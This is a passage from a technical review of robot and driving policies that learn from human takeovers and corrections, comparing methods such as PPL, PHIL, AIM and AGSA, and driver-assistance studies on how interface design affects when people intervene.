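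| DexHiL | Copies it with extra weight if no later takeover followed | No, but success must be known | No | 30 new recordings per task |
| HAPO | Makes it more likely than before | No | No | 20 supervised runs on the real arm |
| TakeAD | Copies it, then ranks it above the policy's choice | No | No | About 33,000 samples from a program over five rounds |
| TakeVLA | Copies it, then rewards staying near it | Yes, in reconstructed scenes | No | About 50,000 samples per round from a program |
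| BEE | Predicts a range of acceptable actions from it | Yes | Yes | About 20 episodes of corrections and 70 more under supervision on real tasks |
| Q-OIL | Gives it a bonus and copies it weakly | Yes | Yes | 17 takeovers for the backpack task |
| HIL-SERL | Stores it as experience | Yes | Yes | More than 12,000 steps with human supervisors |

An operator can usually reward a robot arm by pressing a button when it completes a task, such as putting a peg in a hole. The arm can also try an action, fail and start again. Rewarding a car on a public road is harder because a journey has no single moment of success, and the car's policy can't explore risky responses in traffic. Methods that use weights or preferences are therefore easier to apply to road logs, while BEE and Q-OIL would need a simulator with a suitable reward.

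BEE's correction model could still work on road logs without exploration. It needs only the system's plan and what the driver did instead, and the production cars in the study by Ren and colleagues recorded both. A developer could use the model to find where drivers correct similar plans consistently, then give those parts of the correction more weight in training. This would show where drivers agree, but not whether their shared response was late.

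A critic also has to learn from failures. Liu and colleagues found that an offline reinforcement-learning method did poorly on their deployment data, which they attributed to the difficulty of estimating values. The operator had rescued every failing attempt, so all the recordings ended in success. A developer who wants a useful critic may need some runs without intervention, like those LfDI used in simulation, or another measure of failure.

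Copying corrections still makes sense when they are good, as they were in the tests with a perfect simulated supervisor. A skilled operator with a responsive interface may be close enough to perfect that their corrections are more reliable than the judgments of a critic trained on little data. π∗0.6 takes a similar approach by marking all its experts' corrections as positive.

Copying the corrective actions is also a reasonable first step when the policy can hardly do the task. A policy that almost never brakes in a certain situation needs examples of braking before it can learn much from preferences between its own responses. In the DexHiL experiment, copying without extra weight raised success with the tissue from 2 to 16 out of 20 attempts.

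Copying corrections is riskier when the policy is already good and the new corrections are few. The phone-charging policy's success rate fell by more than a quarter this way, and HAPO's copying baselines forgot tasks they had learned earlier. If the retrained policy has become slower or less reliable in ordinary situations, it is simpler to try lowering the weight of the corrections or keeping the policy closer to its earlier version before adding a critic.

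## Getting earlier and better corrections from people

Weights, preferences and critics help developers make better use of corrections people have already given. Developers can also change the conditions in which people give corrections. Supervisors who can see what the machine is about to do may take over sooner. If they can adjust the steering without switching off the automation, they may also correct errors they would otherwise tolerate.

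### Showing the supervisor what comes next

A supervisor normally has to guess the machine's next move from its current one. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) instead showed supervisors where a car in simulated traffic would go over the next ten steps, or one second, if it kept steering and accelerating the same way. The path appears as a line of dots, green if it is safe and red if it leads to a collision, so the supervisor can take over with a game controller before the error happens.

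Early takeovers leave a gap in the training data. If the supervisor steers around a parked car from 20 metres away, the log contains no example of what to do at 10 metres, where the policy may end up when it drives alone. The researchers' method, PPL, fills this gap with predicted situations. For the next four steps of the predicted path, it trains the policy to prefer the supervisor's action to its own:

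loss = −ln σ( β × [ln π(person's action | predicted situation) − ln π(policy's action | predicted situation)] )

The symbols mean the same as in TakeAD's loss, and β is again 0.1. PPL also copies the supervisor's actions in the situations that actually occurred. Backtracking moves a late correction to an earlier point, whereas PPL applies an early correction to situations the car would have reached without it.

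The supervisor chose the action for the present situation, so it suits predicted situations less well the further ahead they are. Cai and colleagues prove a limit on how far the policy can fall short of the person. The limit rises with the error in these labels and with the difference between the situations in the data and those the policy visits. Using more predicted steps reduces that difference but increases the label error. In the driving test, four steps worked best.

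Training the policy to prefer the person's action worked much better than training it to copy that action. With a simulated supervisor, PPL reached a success rate of 81%. Copying the person's actions in the predicted situations reached only 36%, less than the 42% from copying them only in the situations where the person took them. The person's action was apparently better than the policy's in the predicted situations, but not good enough to copy.

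Five students with driving licences and gaming experience also tested PPL, after practising until they completed ten successful runs in a row. After 10,000 steps, or about 12 minutes, the policy succeeded in 76% of test runs. The best earlier method, PVP, which trains a value function to rate human actions above the policy's, reached 46%. People controlled the car for 29% of the steps with PPL and 49% with PVP.

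These figures do not show how much the display itself helped. Much of the gain probably came from the training, because PPL also had a large lead with simulated supervisors, which used the predicted path to decide when to take over under every method tested.

The display should reduce delay, but it may cause unneeded takeovers because it assumes that the car's action will not change. Suppose a car enters a bend with a 100-metre radius at 20 metres per second, with its wheels still straight. The display would predict that after one second the car will be about 20² / (2 × 100) = 2 metres from the centre of the lane, even if the policy is about to steer correctly. A driver may need the extra time that a two-second preview gives, since the estimated takeover time for someone watching the road is 1.62 seconds, but the false error would then grow to about 8 metres.

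### Previewing a robot's actual plan

Many robot policies plan a whole sequence of movements at once, so an interface can display the real plan. PHIL, a headset system that Jiang and colleagues tested on a robot arm, draws the next 1.5 seconds of the gripper's planned path in the physical workspace, with one coloured trail for each fingertip, and updates it every half-second. The operator takes over by holding a trigger on a hand controller. The headset keeps showing the policy's new plans during the takeover, so the operator can see when to let go.

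PHIL treats the plans displayed during a takeover as rejected, except for the last one before the operator lets go. It pairs each rejected plan with the movements the robot made over the same 1.5 seconds, then trains the policy to favour those movements. The plan and the movements start from the same physical position, so PHIL does not need PPL's assumption that one action suits several future situations. The policy also keeps learning from the original demonstrations.

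With five episodes of corrections per condition, PHIL succeeded in an average of 70.3% of attempts with a diffusion policy and 76.9% with a pretrained VLA. HG-DAgger, trained on corrections that operators gave without the headset, reached 44.0% and 57.8%. This comparison changes both the interface and the training method, but a smaller experiment with the diffusion policy separated them. The HG-DAgger column averages the results for the four tasks given earlier, and the other column shows the results when the policy learned preferences from the same corrections. Each figure covers 100 attempts.

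| Corrections | Copied with HG-DAgger | Preferred to the rejected plan |
|---|---|---|
| Without the preview | 37% | 31% |
| With the preview | 40% | 54% |
| Mixture of the two | 52% | 12% |

The preview had a large effect when the policy learned from preferences, but little effect when it copied the corrections. Copying a mixture of early and late corrections did almost as well as PHIL's best version, without using the rejected plans. A developer who already has many late corrections could therefore try adding some early ones before changing the training method.

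Like PPL, PHIL may add unneeded takeovers, but for a different reason. The robot carries out only the first third of each plan before making a new one, so an operator may object to a movement that the robot would never have made. Slow handovers can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a takeover lasts 3 seconds and the policy makes a plan every half-second from the start, six in all. If the plans become acceptable after 1.5 seconds but the operator keeps control until the end, two of the five rejected plans were good.

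Neither study measured how many of the anticipated errors would have happened. In a simulator, researchers could find out by rerunning each episode without the takeover, as Waymo does with takeovers from its road tests.

### Letting the system request help

A preview still requires someone to watch. If the system requests help when needed, the supervisor can do something else in between. Earlier methods often request help when the policy is uncertain, and they measure uncertainty by the disagreement within an ensemble. Kelly and colleagues used the same measure to estimate danger.

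A policy's uncertainty can be a poor guide to when a person would step in. In one example from *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the car ahead suddenly turns but the policy's uncertainty stays low. In another, uncertainty is high on a curve the car can already handle.

Their method, AIM, bases its requests on how much the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. The supervisor first takes over at will for up to two runs. A neural network then learns to score actions in the situations where the supervisor was in control:

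- The supervisor's own action gets a score of −1.
- The policy's current action gets a score of +1 if it differs from the supervisor's by more than a set amount.

An additional loss carries high scores back to earlier steps, so AIM can request help before the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's. It requests help when the policy's action scores higher than 95% of the scores in situations where the policy has been driving. The supervisor then stays in control until the policy would act in almost the same way. As the policy learns, fewer of its actions get a score of +1.

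In a driving simulator, with a budget of 2,000 steps of the supervisor's attention, AIM reached a success rate of 82%, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger, an uncertainty-based method, and 84% for the supervisor itself. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over ThriftyDAgger in "human take-over cost and learning efficiency", which matches the relative increase in success (82 / 58 is about 1.4). The supervisor controlled 24% of all steps with AIM and 21% with ThriftyDAgger, so the 40% figure does not mean 40% fewer takeovers.

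HG-DAgger reached 61% on the same budget. Because the budget counts every step that someone has to watch, HG-DAgger had only 2,000 steps of driving in total, while AIM had 7,700. This is fair if the supervisor's time is the main expense.

The supervisor in these tests was a trained neural network that responded instantly. A person who has stopped watching needs time to take over. Requested takeovers take 2.72 seconds on average, and a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 54 metres in that time, before the driver's first input. AIM can therefore reduce the work of monitoring but delay corrections, unless its requests come early enough.

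AIM also treats any large difference from the supervisor as the policy's mistake. If a person steers clumsily in some situation, AIM may learn to request help there even though the policy drives better. Its threshold is relative, so AIM picks out roughly the worst-scoring 5% of situations whether 1% or 20% are dangerous.

### Asking people to judge the takeover

Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, designed their system, AGSA, for people who may drive badly. A second learned policy, the gate, decides when the person takes control, for four steps at a time. For each takeover, the person says whether the situation called for it and whether they drove better than in the previous one. The gate learns from both answers which switches lead to better driving in the long run. The driving policy gets a reward of −1 for the step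 before each takeover, as in RLIF, and does not learn from the corrective actions.

The first question provides a label for unneeded takeovers, which ordinary logs lack. LfDI's supervisors also judged their takeovers afterwards, but they rated how late each one was. AGSA should also reduce harm from poor corrections, because the policy never copies them. In one simulated walking task, it scored 114 with a low-skilled supervisor and 129 with a highly skilled one. However, the simulated answers came from the task's true rewards or an expert's value function, so they were probably more reliable than a person's judgement would be.

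Xue and colleagues also tested AGSA with college students who had little or no experience with the driving simulator. The researchers added random delays and bursts of speed to make the students' control less reliable.

| Measure | AGSA | RLIF | PVP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in test runs | 40% | 19% | 17% |
| Training steps that required the person | 39.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Safety cost per test run | 5.8 | 3.9 | 6.1 |
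| Concentration needed (out of 5) | 1.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Stress (out of 5) | 2.0 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

Students found AGSA much less demanding, and its policy succeeded about twice as often. But the policy also collided or left the road more times than RLIF's, perhaps partly because it drove farther in each run.

Neither AIM nor AGSA can request help with an error it does not detect. In AGSA, the person gives no feedback between requests, so an undetected error gets the same reward of 0 as good driving. Suppose the car makes 100 errors and the gate detects 70. If an attentive person could also take over at will and caught 60% of the other 30, 12 errors would go uncorrected instead of 30. But the main attraction of these systems is that the person does not have to watch, and drivers' attention already declines as they get used to automation.

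Reviewing random recordings would reveal some of the missed errors, but slowly. If the 30 errors are spread over 10,000 road segments, someone who checks 500 segments will find 1.5 of them on average.

### Making it easier to step in

People also consider how much effort it takes to take over, which MILE represents with the number c. In the earlier braking example, raising c from 1 to 2 lowers the probability of a takeover from about 81% to 52% when the supervisor expects the robot to carry on. The supervisor's opinion of the robot is the same in both cases, so a clumsy interface can make a policy look better than it is.

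Driver-assistance systems differ in how they respond when the driver steers within the lane. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist keep centring the car. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise stop centring it, at least in the versions that Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) studied in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. They surveyed 1,260 owners, about 315 for each carmaker. The owners watched videos filmed from a car of their own make with the assistance on, then said what they would do. The table, based on figures from IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), compares owners whose systems stay on with owners whose systems stop.

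| Situation | Would steer to one side of the lane | Would keep both hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Empty road | 36% more likely | Similar |
| Passing a pickup and trailer close to the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Passing a pickup and trailer that have been weaving | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

Mueller suggests that drivers may be less willing to step in when they have to keep switching the system back on. But most owners in all four groups believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so many can't have been consciously trying to avoid switching it back on. Experience may still have shaped their habits. The owners chose their cars, so the groups may have differed from the start. The survey also measured intentions rather than driving.

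An experiment can avoid the problem of drivers choosing their own system. In *Take the Wheel* (2016), Mok, Johns and colleagues tested 40 adults in Stanford University's driving simulator. For 20 of them, the car weaved within its lane four times, for ten seconds each time. Ten of these drivers could take over only by pressing a button that switched the automation off. The other ten could also grab the wheel, which gave them full control until they let go.

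Nine of the ten drivers with the extra option intervened, compared with five of the ten who had only the button. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and would not have been if one fewer driver had used the extra option. A second study found almost no difference among high-school students (seven intervened with the extra option and six without it) or people aged 60 to 77 (three in each group). Across all age groups, 19 of 30 drivers with the extra option intervened, compared with 14 of 30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

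The drivers' comments are more informative than the counts. Many said the car had not driven badly enough to justify switching off the automation. All the older drivers noticed the poor driving, but many still trusted the car, and many found the simulator hard to steer. A log would show no takeover for these drivers, although they had seen the fault. The button could also make a takeover look late, because four of the five adults who intervened without the extra option first grabbed the wheel, which did nothing.

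An easier way to intervene should therefore reduce missed takeovers, but it may also lead drivers to intervene more often for comfort. Suppose a car makes one error on each of 100 road segments out of 10,000. With the easier method, drivers might catch 90 of these errors instead of 60, and intervene on 5% of the other 9,900 segments instead of 2%. The log would then contain 30 more of the errors, but the share of interventions that mark an error would fall from 23% to 15%.

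Shared steering also makes the driver's correction harder to identify. In the Stanford simulator, drivers had full control while they held the wheel, so the recording would show what they did. When lane centring stays on, the car's path reflects both the driver's steering and the system's. A driver may push the wheel hard enough to move the car half a metre with the system off, but only 30 centimetres with the system resisting. A policy that copies the path would learn the smaller movement. To avoid this, developers need to record the driver's force on the wheel separately from the system's steering command.
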